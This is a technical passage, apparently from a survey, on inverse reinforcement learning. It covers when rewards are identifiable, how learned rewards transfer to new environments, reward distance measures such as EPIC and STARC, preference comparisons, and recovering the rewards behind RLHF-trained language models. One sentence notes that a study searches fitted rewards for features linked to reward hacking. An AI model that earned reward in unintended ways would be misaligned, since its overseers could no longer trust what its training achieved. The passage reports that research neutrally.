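A known deadline can partly replace a second environment, as in the earlier two-step example. In *Learning True Objectives*, Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) study an entropy-regularised demonstrator in one environment with a fixed time limit. At each step, they write one linear equation for each action in each state the agent could be in. The unknowns are the rewards, which stay the same throughout, and the values, which change from step to step. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if the rewards in any two solutions to these equations differ only by a constant shift.

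Cao and colleagues give a condition for the same situation, but checking it means going through all sequences of actions, and their number grows exponentially with the time limit. The check by Shehab and colleagues takes polynomial time. In a 5 × 5 grid with 15 steps, the reward was identifiable when the agent sometimes stayed in place by accident, but not when it always moved. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, an agent that always moves alternates between black and white squares, just as the commuter alternates between homes and workplaces.

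Another source of variation is a demonstrator whose mistakes have a known maximum size. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) considers an observer who watches one optimal agent and several worse ones in the same environment and knows an upper limit on each worse agent's loss. In the three-state example, suppose a second agent starts in B and stays there. Its loss is 9 × (R(C) − R(B)). If the observer knows that this loss is at most 7.2, R(C) can exceed R(B) by at most 0.8. The optimal agent's behaviour alone sets no such limit. But a constant reward still fits, and the observer has to learn the limit on the loss from something other than the behaviour.

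### Does the demonstrator stay the same?

All the results for several environments assume that the reward stays the same across them and that the observer knows how the demonstrator plans in each. The first assumption can easily fail. A mouse that found food in the first ten mazes may care less about food in the eleventh, and two people with different discount factors may well have different rewards too.

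Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one demonstrator while its surroundings change, as they constantly do in economics and finance. This keeps the person the same but depends on the surroundings happening to change. Rawat and Rust's Danish car tax, for example, offered no second environment. An experimenter could also imitate a lower discount factor by ending the task at random. If the task ends with probability 4/9 after every step, a demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.9 should plan as if it were 0.5, provided they understand and believe the odds.

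An observer can sometimes tell from the data that the assumption fails. Suppose the agent in the halving experiment underestimates its chances and treats every probability p as p². It then gambles only when p exceeds 0.447, and the observer concludes that R(B) is 0.447. Every choice in the series is consistent with this answer, but a test without chance would contradict it. In such a test, the agent in A can either go to B and stay there, or wait in A for some extra steps before going to C for good. If R(B) were 0.447, it would accept at most 7 extra steps, but with the true reward it accepts up to 15. The observer then knows that something is wrong, but not whether the agent misjudges probabilities or delays.

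In other cases nothing looks wrong. Suppose the demonstrator with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 has λ = 1 in the first environment but λ = 2 in the second, perhaps because the new situation confuses it. Its second set of log-ratios is then 0.05 and 0.25 instead of 0.10 and 0.50. An observer who assumes λ = 1 throughout can still solve all the equations, but wrongly concludes that the reward for being in C is 1.63 higher than for being in A, and that the reward for pressing the button for C is 0.56 lower than for pressing the one for A. A third environment could reveal the mistake, but only if the observer checks for it.

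Neither Amin and Singh nor Rolland and colleagues tested the assumption, because they simulated demonstrators whose reward and way of planning never changed. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that people do not follow the entropy-regularised model. Their results also hold if another strongly convex penalty replaces the entropy bonus, but they do not establish whether such a penalty describes real behaviour any better.

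### Games, where the observer's own policy is the experiment

An observer who interacts with an agent is part of that agent's environment, so the observer can run an experiment by changing its own behaviour. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies repeated games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it. The leader wants to learn the follower's reward so that it can choose a better policy.

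Suppose rangers patrol a reserve with probability q, and a poacher decides each day whether to hunt or stay at home. Staying at home gives a reward of 0. Hunting gives x if there is no patrol and −y if there is one, so its average reward is (1 − q)x − qy. If the rangers always patrol half the time, they can learn only (x − y)/2 from the poacher's choices. This equals 0.5 both when x = 2 and y = 1 and when x = 11 and y = 10. In both cases, an entropy-regularised poacher with λ = 1 hunts on 62% of days. If the rangers raise q to 0.8, the first poacher still hunts on 40% of days and the second on 0.3%. The rangers can find x and y by watching the poacher at two patrol rates, but not by watching at only one, however long they watch.

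Bergerault and colleagues prove that this can make the learned reward useless for choosing a policy. In some games, whatever fixed policy the leader uses to collect data, no method can guarantee a loss below a certain positive amount with probability greater than 1/2, even with unlimited data. Their method instead changes the leader's policy every round. It fits the follower's reward by maximum likelihood, then chooses the policy whose response should be most informative about the weight combinations that are still uncertain. After a warm-up phase, the leader's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of rounds, so halving the loss takes four times as many rounds. Apart from logarithmic factors, no method has a faster rate in the worst case.

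The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the leader knows how noisy the follower is. The required warm-up can be very long, because it grows exponentially with the size of the follower's possible rewards relative to the follower's noise. In a simulated anti-poaching game, the method matched or beat all the alternatives, including some that learned from an equilibrium the leader would not normally know. The games consist of single moves, and extending the method to games with many states is an open problem.

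The follower also responds to each policy without considering how its response affects what the leader learns. A poacher who knew that the rangers were adjusting their patrols to his behaviour could gain by avoiding his favourite places for a while, and the rangers would then learn the wrong reward.

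## When does the remaining ambiguity lead to a wrong policy?

An observer who cannot run more experiments has to work with a reward that may not be the demonstrator's. Whether this does harm depends on how the observer uses the reward. In the three-state example, the rewards (0, 0.2, 1) and (0.9, 0, 1) give the same best policy but opposite rankings of A and B.

### Matching the data to the use

Skalse and colleagues turn this into a test. Take a source of data, such as a noisy demonstrator in a known environment, and put two rewards in the same data group if they would produce the same unlimited data. Then take an intended use, such as computing the optimal policies in some environment, and put two rewards in the same use group if they give the same result. The data are sufficient if every data group lies inside a single use group. If f(R) is the data that a reward R produces and g(R) is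 the result of using R, the condition is that for all rewards

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

With enough data, a learner finds a reward in the same data group as the true one, but the data do not determine which. This doesn't affect the result if the condition holds, but otherwise the learner can get the wrong result even with unlimited data.

For uses in the environment where the demonstrations took place, the groups follow from the harmless changes described earlier:

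| Source of data | Optimal policies | Ranking of all policies | Action-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrator that takes every optimal action | sufficient | not sufficient | not sufficient |
| Noisy demonstrator with known noise | sufficient | sufficient | not sufficient |

The noisy demonstrator fails only the last test. Its data cannot distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping, which shifts the action-values without changing how policies compare.

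Most of the data sources that Skalse and colleagues study are enough to compute an optimal policy in the same environment. The exception is error-free comparisons between trajectories. They can show that trajectory B ranks between A and C, but not whether getting B for certain is better than a gamble between A and C. When outcomes are random, the best policy may depend on this.

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources leaves less ambiguity than either source alone if neither source's groups of indistinguishable reward functions all fit inside the other's. They expect data from other environments to help more, though, because most sources from a single environment seem to have similar ambiguity.

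Lazzati and Metelli object that this test is hard to apply to complicated sources and that it treats negligible and disastrous differences alike. Suppose the data determined everything in the three-state example except B's reward, which could be anywhere between 0.199 and 0.2. The data would still fail the test for computing action-values, although no action-value would be wrong by more than 0.002.

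### Two swapped buttons

So far the observer has used the reward in the environment where it was learned. Now suppose the agent moves by pressing a button for A, B or C, and somebody swaps two of them, so that button A leads to C and button C leads to A. Before the swap, the observer watched an entropy-regularised demonstrator with λ = 1. The true reward explains what it saw, and so does the short-sighted reward, which gives −1.54, −1.36 and −0.64 for pressing buttons A, B and C in any state. After the swap, entropy-regularised agents with these two rewards behave very differently:

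| Agent's reward | Moves to A | Moves to B | Moves to C | Expected true reward from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.215 | 0.257 | 0.528 | 5.2 |
| Short-sighted reward | 0.528 | 0.257 | 0.215 | 2.4 |

An agent that optimises the short-sighted reward without an entropy bonus does even worse. It always presses button C, so it stays in A forever and earns nothing, when it could have earned 9.

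The short-sighted reward fails after the swap because it depends on which button the agent presses rather than where the agent arrives. A reward that assigned the same three numbers to arriving in A, B or C would equal the true reward plus potential shaping. It would therefore be safe in every environment with the same discount factor, and an agent with this reward would still favour C after the swap. Before the swap, pressing button C meant arriving in C. The two rewards differed only on transitions that never happened, so changing one into the other is a case of next-state redistribution.

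Skalse and colleagues show how bad this can get. Let P₁ be the transition probabilities where the observer learned the reward, P₂ those where somebody will use it, and L(s, a) any set of numbers at all. Their Theorem 4.2 states that some reward R₂ differs from the true reward only by redistribution under P₁ and satisfies

Σ P₂(s′ | s, a) R₂(s, a, s′) = L(s, a), summed over s′

for every state and action whose transition probabilities changed. R₂ fits the demonstrations perfectly, yet its average rewards in the changed part of the environment can be anything. This holds for optimal and noisy demonstrators alike, because redistribution leaves all action-values unchanged.

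The version of the example where moves succeed with probability 0.8 shows why. For an attempt to move from A to C, a reward of x for success and y for failure fits if 0.8x + 0.2y = 0. If the success rate drops to 0.7, the observer's average reward becomes 0.7x + 0.3y. With x = −20 and y = 80, the average is 0 at the first rate and 10 at the second. Two different success rates always give two independent equations, so the second average can take any value while the first stays at 0.

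The theorem covers even tiny changes, such as the gap between a simulator and the real world, but only because it allows rewards of any size. If the success rate drops to 0.79, an average of 10 requires x = −200 and y = 800. If all rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the same drop changes the average by at most 0.02. A limit on reward size helps much less after the button swap, because the new transitions can have any reward within the limit.

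### Why this does not contradict the results for two environments

Cao et al. and Rolland et al. proved that demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments identify the reward up to a constant, which would be enough to predict behaviour in any environment. Their proofs assume that the demonstrator has the same reward f(s, a) in both environments. If the reward depends on the next state, f(s, a) is the average Σ P(s′ | s, a) R(s, a, s′), which usually changes with the transition probabilities, so the two environments no longer have the same unknowns. If the reward is a fixed f(s, a), it cannot be redistributed across next states, and Theorem 4.2 does not apply.

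Some rewards that depend on the next state can be rewritten to fit the assumption. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 for arriving in C is equivalent, through potential shaping, to a reward of 1.11 for each step that starts in C. A penalty for failed attempts can't be rewritten this way, because its average depends on how often attempts fail. For it to fit, the observer would have to include the failure in the state, so that "in A after a failed attempt" is a separate state.

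A fixed f(s, a) does not make one environment sufficient either. The short-sighted reward has this form, and it still failed after the swap.

### How large can the loss be?

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) bounds the loss when a learned reward f(s, a) is used in a new environment. A year earlier, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour had shown that perfect transfer to every environment in even a small neighbourhood requires knowing the reward up to a constant. Nobody achieves this with finite data, so the 2024 paper studies learned rewards that explain the demonstrations only approximately.

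Their example has two states, one with a reward of 1 and one with none. In one environment, the demonstrator's actions have no effect on where it goes next. In another, they have a slight effect in one of the states. The two environments pass Rolland and colleagues' rank test however slight that effect is. But a learner can get the reward backwards, with −1 in place of 1, and still explain the behaviour in both almost perfectly, because the demonstrator's actions made so little difference. In a third environment, where one choice fully determines the next state, an agent with the backwards reward loses about 4.81, and no agent could collect more than 10.

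Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the rank test with a measure of how different two environments are. In each environment, the changes to f that leave a noisy demonstrator's behaviour the same have the form γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), and together they make up a flat subspace of all possible changes. Two such subspaces always share the constant changes. Apart from these, the smallest angle between them is θ₂ (the second principal angle). If θ₂ is zero, both environments hide some further change, and more data will not reveal it. Suppose that each demonstrator falls short of the optimum by at most ε̂ when judged by the learned reward. A policy computed from that reward then falls short under the true reward, in any environment, by at most

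ε̂ / (K sin²(θ₂/2))

where K depends on the discount factor, the noise and the size of the rewards.

In the three-state example, the angle is 59 degrees if the observer also watches the demonstrator after somebody rotates all three buttons. If only 1% of presses follow the rotated wiring, the angle is half a degree, and the sine term makes the bound about 13,000 times larger. If the second environment only swaps buttons A and C, button B works the same way in both environments, so the angle is zero and there is no guarantee.

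With a single environment, their bound depends on the *largest* angle between the old subspace and the new one. A reward learned in one environment therefore still works in another whose transition probabilities differ only slightly. Swapping A and C gives an angle of 84 degrees, close to the maximum of 90, so the bound allows a large loss like the one in the example.

These bounds are too loose to estimate how many demonstrations a project needs. With an entropy bonus, 1/K contains the factors exp(2R / (λ(1 − γ))) and k^(2 + 1/(1 − γ)), where R is the largest possible reward and k is the number of actions. For R = 1, λ = 1, γ = 0.9 and three actions, these two factors alone multiply to about 2.6 × 10¹⁴. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants are large and come from a worst-case analysis. The angle still seems to matter in practice. In simulations of a windy grid, they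 learned a reward from one demonstrator with a north wind and another with an east wind, then tested it with a south wind and with rearranged actions. When the training winds were stronger, the angle was larger and the losses were smaller.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) splits the loss into two parts. One part shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrated trajectories. The other is a bias from reward changes that affect behaviour in the new environment but not in any environment where the observer collected data. More demonstrations in the same environments do not reduce this bias.

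They tested this on randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method saw 100 trajectories from a simulated noisy demonstrator and then had to act in 1,000 environments it had never seen. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100. In one test, the ten training environments all differed from each other to a similar degree, and in the other they differed unevenly:

| What the method learned from | Even differences | Uneven differences |
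|---|---|---|
| Reward, from the most informative of ten environments each time | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward, from ten environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward, from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Actions only, copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Here, a reward learned in one environment transferred worse than copying the demonstrator, although the usual argument for learning a reward is that it transfers better than a policy. The learned reward did better only with demonstrations from several environments. When some of these environments differed more than others, going through them in turn was hardly better than copying.

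In a maze task, the program often chose mazes in which the demonstrator could not reach any goal. If a noisy demonstrator wanders evenly around such a maze, the learner can infer that the reachable squares all have the same reward. In these tests, the demonstrators were simulated and the learner knew their noise level.

### Choosing a policy when several rewards remain

One way to get a definite policy is to pick one reward by convention and estimate it well. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) fix the average reward that some reference policy earns in each state, which generalises the economists' anchor action. Only one f(s, a) then fits the demonstrations. Estimating it in the old environment and then planning in the new one carries errors from the first step directly into the second. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations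 for both environments together, which cancels the leading effect of one of these errors. They call their estimators "minimax" because of how they solve the equations; the method does not account for uncertainty about which reward is true.

With unlimited data, the joint method and the two-step method give the same answer, which is correct only if the convention is correct. For example, the convention that button A has zero reward gives the short-sighted reward plus 1.54. After the swap, a better estimator would only get closer to the policy that moves to A 52.8% of the time.

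Lazzati and Metelli's worst-case rule keeps every feasible reward instead. If J^π(R) is the expected total reward of policy π in the new environment and J*(R) is the highest total that any policy can achieve there, their rule chooses the π that minimises

the largest value of J*(R) − J^π(R) over all feasible rewards R

Suppose the observer saw an optimal demonstrator always go to C, but the way to C is now closed and the agent starts in A. In standard form, B's reward can be up to 1 higher or up to 1 lower than A's. Staying in A or moving to B and staying there could therefore each lose up to 9 compared with the best policy. Tossing a coin between A and B at every step loses at most 4.5, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss.

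The guaranteed figure, 4.5 here, also measures how uninformative the demonstrations are for this purpose. If it is too high, the observer needs more data or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm so far covers only a simpler task, which is to estimate how much better one given policy is than another. They tested it on a simulated three-lane road. For a person called Alice, the true value of always steering right was 0.39 higher than that of always steering left. The algorithm used six pieces of feedback from her, a mix of demonstrations and comparisons. Across the rewards that fit all six, the difference ranged from −0.62 to 1.02, so the feedback did not determine which policy she preferred. The algorithm returned the midpoint, 0.2, which cannot be wrong by more than 0.82. A method that picked an arbitrary reward that fit the feedback could have been wrong by as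 much as 1.64.

Sometimes the observer also knows a policy that is clearly bad. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* suggests choosing the feasible reward that maximises the gap between the demonstrators' return and the bad policy's. With random behaviour as the bad policy, this rule selects the reward (0, 0, 1) in the three-state example. That reward gives A and B the same value, so it provides no basis for choosing between them once C can no longer be reached.

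### Measuring the difference between two rewards

In a simulation, researchers know the true reward and can check how close a learned reward comes to it. Comparing the two number by number would be misleading. Doubling a reward changes its values but not how it ranks policies, while the rewards (0, 0.0002, 0.001) and (0, −0.0002, −0.001) are numerically close but rank all policies in opposite order. Researchers therefore remove differences that don't affect the ranking before measuring the distance between the rewards.

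Gleave and colleagues proposed the first such measure, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), in 2020. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, describe how it works. Let M(s) be the average reward for leaving s by a random action to a random next state, and let m be the average of M over all states. To remove potential shaping, EPIC replaces each reward by

R(s, a, s′) + γM(s′) − M(s) − γm

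It then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over random transitions and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). Correlation ignores scale, so multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change the distance. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

EPIC does not use the transition probabilities. This is convenient when nobody knows where the reward will be used, but it also means that the distance between two rewards is the same in every environment. With uniform sampling, the distance between the true reward and the short-sighted reward is 0.71 both before and after the button swap, even though the two rewards lead to the same behaviour before the swap and the short-sighted agent heads for the worst state after it.

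Wulfe and colleagues introduced DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance) in 2022. It draws the next states in its averages from the environment's real transition probabilities. Like EPIC, it removes only potential shaping and scale.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) also removes next-state redistribution. One version takes any fixed policy π, such as acting at random, and computes its values V^π under the reward. It then replaces the reward of each action by

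Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV^π(s′)] − V^π(s), summed over s′

This is how much better the action is than following π. The next step divides all these numbers by their size, for example the square root of the sum of their squares. The last step takes an ordinary distance between the two results, which here ranges from 0 to 2.

In the three-state example with random π, the true reward and the short-sighted reward both give −0.36, −0.18 and 0.54 for buttons A, B and C before the swap, so the distance between them is 0. After the swap, the true reward gives 0.54, −0.18 and −0.36, while the short-sighted reward gives the same values as before, so the distance is 1.89. An observer who doesn't know the true reward can still calculate this distance for any two candidate rewards that fit the data. A large distance suggests that the demonstrations do not determine what to do in the new environment.

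### What does a small distance guarantee?

Suppose that R₂ rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, so that somebody who optimises R₂ may switch from π₁ to π₂. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that for every STARC distance d, the loss under R₁ satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (J₁ of the best policy − J₁ of the worst policy) × d(R₁, R₂)

The constant U depends on the environment but not on the rewards. A lower bound of the same form, with a smaller constant, holds for some pair of policies. A large distance therefore means that some switch between policies loses a lot of reward. Any other measure with both bounds differs from STARC by at most constant factors.

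Gleave and colleagues proved that the EPIC distance between two rewards bounds the loss from using the optimal policy for the wrong one. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues extend this to all pairs of policies, but point out that the bound is proportional to the size of the numbers in R₁, not to the difference between the best and worst policies. This matters when a reward has large numbers that never affect behaviour. For example, we can take the reward of the three-state example and its negative, and add 1,000 to both for pressing button A in state A and arriving in C. This never happens with the original wiring, so the two rewards still rank all policies in opposite order, but their EPIC distance is only about 0.002. Wulfe and colleagues did not prove any bound on the loss for DARD.

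To compare the measures, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. They computed distances for 49,152 pairs of rewards, along with the loss from using the optimal policy for one reward when the other was true. The correlation between distance and loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the version of STARC described above. STARC's correlation rose to 0.873 when they used sums of absolute values instead of squares. EPIC was more sensitive to such choices, and its correlation dropped to 0.052 with one combination.

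STARC can be much less accurate when researchers estimate it from samples. In a simulated robot arm with continuous states, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped version of itself was about 0.90, although the true distance is 0. The estimate for the reward and its exact negative was 1.71, when it should have been 2. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues suggest that sampling noise inflates small distances because the method adds up absolute values. They also note that the estimates still ranked five rewards in the expected order. This ranking is enough to tell which of two learned rewards is closer to the true one, but an estimate of 0.90 for a perfectly safe reward cannot certify that the loss will be small.

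## Do comparisons between behaviours leave the same ambiguity?

An observer can also learn a reward by showing a judge two recordings of behaviour and asking which is better. The judge doesn't have to perform the task, and can compare behaviour that no good demonstrator would show. These comparisons remove some of the ambiguity that demonstrations leave. How much they remove depends on which recordings the judge compares and how the judge makes mistakes.

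A recording can be a whole episode or a fragment of one. Its return G is the discounted total of its rewards. Researchers usually describe the judge with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the judge prefers recording ζ₁ to recording ζ₂ with probability

P(ζ₁ over ζ₂) = exp(β G(ζ₁)) / [exp(β G(ζ₁)) + exp(β G(ζ₂))] = σ(β [G(ζ₁) − G(ζ₂)])

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, and β again sets how reliable the choices are. With β = 1, a judge whose reward is the one in the three-state example prefers one step in C to one step in B with probability σ(0.8) = 0.69.

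### What each kind of comparison determines

Suppose the judge compares all possible fragments, often enough for the observer to know every probability, and the observer knows β. Skalse and colleagues prove that these comparisons fix the reward of every transition that can happen. Their proof compares a single transition with an empty fragment, which has a return of 0. If the judge prefers the transition with probability p, then

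R(s, a, s′) = (1/β) log [p / (1 − p)]

In the three-state example, the judge prefers a step in C to nothing 73.1% of the time, a step in B 55.0% and a step in A 50%. From these rates, the formula gives rewards of 1, 0.2 and 0.

A demonstrator in a single environment never reveals this much. Potential shaping with Φ(B) = 3 leaves a demonstrator's behaviour the same, but it changes the reward for moving from A to B from 0 to 2.7, so the judge now prefers that move to a zero-reward alternative 94% of the time. Comparisons also reveal next-state redistribution, because the judge sees what happened after each action. In the version where moves sometimes fail, a reward of 1 for success and −4 for failure produced the same behaviour as 0 for both. A judge with the first reward prefers the successful move 99% of the time, while a judge with the second has no preference. Comparisons of real recordings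 still reveal nothing about transitions that never happen, such as button C leading to A before the button swap.

The result depends on asking people whether one step is better than nothing, which is an odd question. If both fragments always have the same length, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change any answer. Skalse and colleagues leave open what effect other limits on fragment length would have.

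Comparisons of whole episodes determine less about the reward than comparisons of fragments. Shaping changes the return of an endless episode by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. If Φ has the same value in all starting states, every return shifts by the same amount, so the comparisons don't change. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of whole episodes leave exactly this kind of shaping undetermined, along with the rewards of transitions that no episode can reach. Any potential meets the condition if every episode starts in A, but one with Φ(B) = 3 fails it if episodes can also start in B. Going from B to C and staying there is worth 9.2, and going from A to C is worth 9, so the judge prefers the first episode 55% of the time. After shaping, the first return drops to 6.2 while the other stays at 9, and the judge prefers the first episode only 6% of the time.

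A judge who never errs gives only a ranking of the recordings. If the recordings are fragments of episodes, this ranking never determines the scale of the reward. In some environments it leaves only the scale open, but in others it may also allow any distortion that keeps zero at zero and the rewards of single transitions in the same order. For whole episodes, nobody has worked out exactly what the ranking leaves open.

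The judge could also compare lotteries, such as a guaranteed episode against a 50% chance of each of two others. If the judge ranks lotteries by expected return, the rankings reveal everything that noisy comparisons of whole episodes reveal except the reward's scale. If β is unknown, noisy comparisons don't reveal the scale either, and neither do a noisy demonstrator's choices.

| What the judge compares | What unlimited data leave open |
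|---|---|
| Fragments, with Bradley-Terry noise and known β | Rewards of impossible transitions |
| Whole episodes, with the same noise | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states; rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Fragments, without errors | Scale and impossible transitions; in some environments, also distortions that keep the order and zero |
| Lotteries over whole episodes, without errors | As for noisy whole episodes, and scale |

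### When an order is not enough

In the three-state example, error-free comparisons of fragments determine the reward up to scale, because the observer can vary how long the agent spends in each state. The judge prefers one step in C to six steps in B (worth 0.94), but prefers seven steps in B (worth 1.04) to one step in C. B's reward must therefore be between 0.192 and 0.213 times C's. Comparing fragments that mix steps in A, B and C narrows this range as far as the observer likes.

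This fails if the agent cannot stay anywhere. Suppose an agent begins in a state with no reward and makes one choice. It can go to B for certain, or take a gamble that leads to C or A with equal probability. It collects the reward of the state it reaches, and the process ends. Let A be worth 0 and C be worth 1, and compare two possible rewards for B:

| Reward of B | Returns of all possible fragments, in order | Value of choosing B | Value of the gamble |
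|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0, 0.18, 0.2, 0.9, 1 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0, 0.72, 0.8, 0.9, 1 | 0.72 | 0.45 |

The order of the fragments is the same in both rows, so an error-free judge gives the same answer to every question. But the agent should gamble in the first case and choose B in the second, and the wrong choice loses 0.27 either way. If nothing were random, the agent would only have to pick the best fragment it could reach, so the order would be enough.

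A Bradley-Terry judge with β = 1 prefers a step in C to a step in B 69% of the time in the first case and 55% in the second, so the observer can tell the two cases apart. As with noisy demonstrators, this works only if the judge makes large errors less often than small ones.

Suppose instead that the judge makes a mistake in 10% of all comparisons, whatever the gap. An observer who wrongly applied the Bradley-Terry formula would calculate the same gap of log 9, or about 2.2, for C and B, B and A, and C and A. The gap between C and A should be the sum of the other two, so comparing all three pairs would show that the formula doesn't fit this judge.

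### One free constant per prompt

Companies commonly train language models on comparisons, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a program fits to their choices a reward r(x, y) for answering prompt x with y. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to earn that reward. Relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

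Under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)). Adding any number f(x) to the reward of every answer to prompt x does not change this difference. Suppose one prompt has answers worth 2 and 1, and another has answers worth 0.5 and −0.5. The judge prefers the better answer 73% of the time in both cases, and would still do so if the second pair were worth 10.5 and 9.5. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt therefore cannot show whether the answers to one prompt are better than the answers to another.

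In the earlier terms, each prompt is a starting state and the process ends after the answer, so adding f(x) to the reward is potential shaping with Φ(x) = −f(x). Noisy comparisons of whole episodes would force Φ to be equal in all starting states only if the judge compared episodes with different starts. The judge here only compares answers to the same prompt, so the comparisons leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt.

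Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by such a function f(x). Their first lemma states that equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities. Their second states that equivalent rewards also lead to the same trained model. RLHF maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, λ times the average of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], which discourages the model π from moving far from a reference model π_ref. The best policy is

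π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies the exponential by exp(f(x) / λ) for every answer to x. It multiplies Z(x) by the same factor, so the two cancel.

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + λ log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so the log-ratio alone is an equivalent reward. Direct preference optimisation puts this log-ratio into the Bradley-Terry formula and fits the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it did at least as well as RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue. These experiments measured the quality of the answers, which does not depend on the constants.

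The constants do matter if somebody uses the reward for another purpose, such as flagging every answer below a fixed score. An answer's score then depends on its prompt's constant, which the comparisons do not determine.

### Recovering the reward of a trained language model

Outsiders usually cannot see the reward used to train a language model, so several studies have treated the trained model as the demonstrator and applied inverse reinforcement learning to its answers. They typically pair an answer from the trained model with one from the model before RLHF, and assume the trained model's answer is better.

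The formula for the best policy partly justifies this. Suppose RLHF has reached its optimum and the earlier model served as the reference. If an observer sees two answers to a prompt, one from each model, the probability that y₁ came from the trained model is

π(y₁ | x) π_ref(y₂ | x) / [π(y₁ | x) π_ref(y₂ | x) + π(y₂ | x) π_ref(y₁ | x)] = σ([r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] / λ)

This is the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1/λ. Unlimited pairs therefore determine r/λ up to one constant per prompt. An observer who can read both models' probabilities doesn't need the pairs, because the log-ratio of those probabilities gives r/λ up to the same constants. However, this reward is only a restatement of the model's behaviour. *IR³* (2026) makes this objection and instead fits a separate reward network, then searches it for features linked to reward hacking (earning reward in unintended ways).

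In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tested whether such a method could recover a reward they knew. They used RLHF, with a reward from a toxicity classifier, to make two small models of 70 million and 410 million parameters less toxic. They then fitted a new reward, a weighted sum of the base model's internal features, to score the trained models' non-toxic answers above the original models' toxic ones. On test comments, the fitted rewards separated toxic from non-toxic text with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger.

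Accuracy is weak evidence that a method has recovered the reward. It shows that toxic comments mostly score below non-toxic ones, but not by how much, and the size of the difference can matter, as in the gamble above.

Joselowitz and colleagues also retrained the original models with the fitted rewards. The share of toxic continuations was then:

| Model | Before RLHF | RLHF with the true reward | RLHF with the fitted reward |
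|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

The result for the smaller model is more informative. Even the true reward made little difference to the larger model, so a poor reward could have done almost as well.

Joselowitz and colleagues observed this ambiguity when they saved the fitted reward after each of 60 rounds of training. Eight of these rewards classified comments similarly well but assigned different scores. Some gave large penalties to toxic text, while others gave large bonuses to non-toxic text. They call this variation a strength, because the different rewards could reflect different human preferences. But a single classifier had supplied the true reward, so the variation cannot have come from disagreement between people. Some of it may also be harmless, since adding a constant to every score turns a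 penalty for toxic text into a bonus for non-toxic text.

### Attempts to reduce the ambiguity

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) focus on pairs of answers that the fitted reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. Their method requires a larger margin between the two answers in these "failures", and they prove that this makes the set of feasible rewards strictly smaller.

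The proof is correct for the margin version of the method, but the reduction comes only from restricting the reward's scale. If a reward meets a margin of 1 on every pair and the failures now require a margin of 2, doubling the reward meets the new requirement and ranks all answers as before. Every ranking that was possible without the larger margins is therefore still possible with them. The larger margins can change which reward the algorithm picks, but only experiments can show whether it picks a better one.

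Patel and colleagues ran such experiments on small detoxified models. For a model with 410 million parameters, they compared the fitted rewards with the true one, using two measures of classification (F1 and AUC, where higher is better) and a version of the STARC distance, which ranges from 0 to 2:

| Method | F1 | AUC | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
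| With failures identified from true toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| With failures identified from small margins | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The method that classified best learned a reward further from the true one than the standard method did. In the text, Patel and colleagues claim the opposite, that identifying failures without labels gave the lowest distance. They also report less variation between runs, but in their results the distance varied more for all four failure-aware methods than for the two standard ones.

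The distance may count some harmless differences as errors. It subtracts one average from all scores, but comparisons between responses to the same prompt leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt. In a retraining test on another small model, toxicity fell to about 6% with the failure-aware reward, compared with 9% for the standard method and 4% for the true reward. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their data cover only detoxification, so the fitted reward may miss the model's other preferences.

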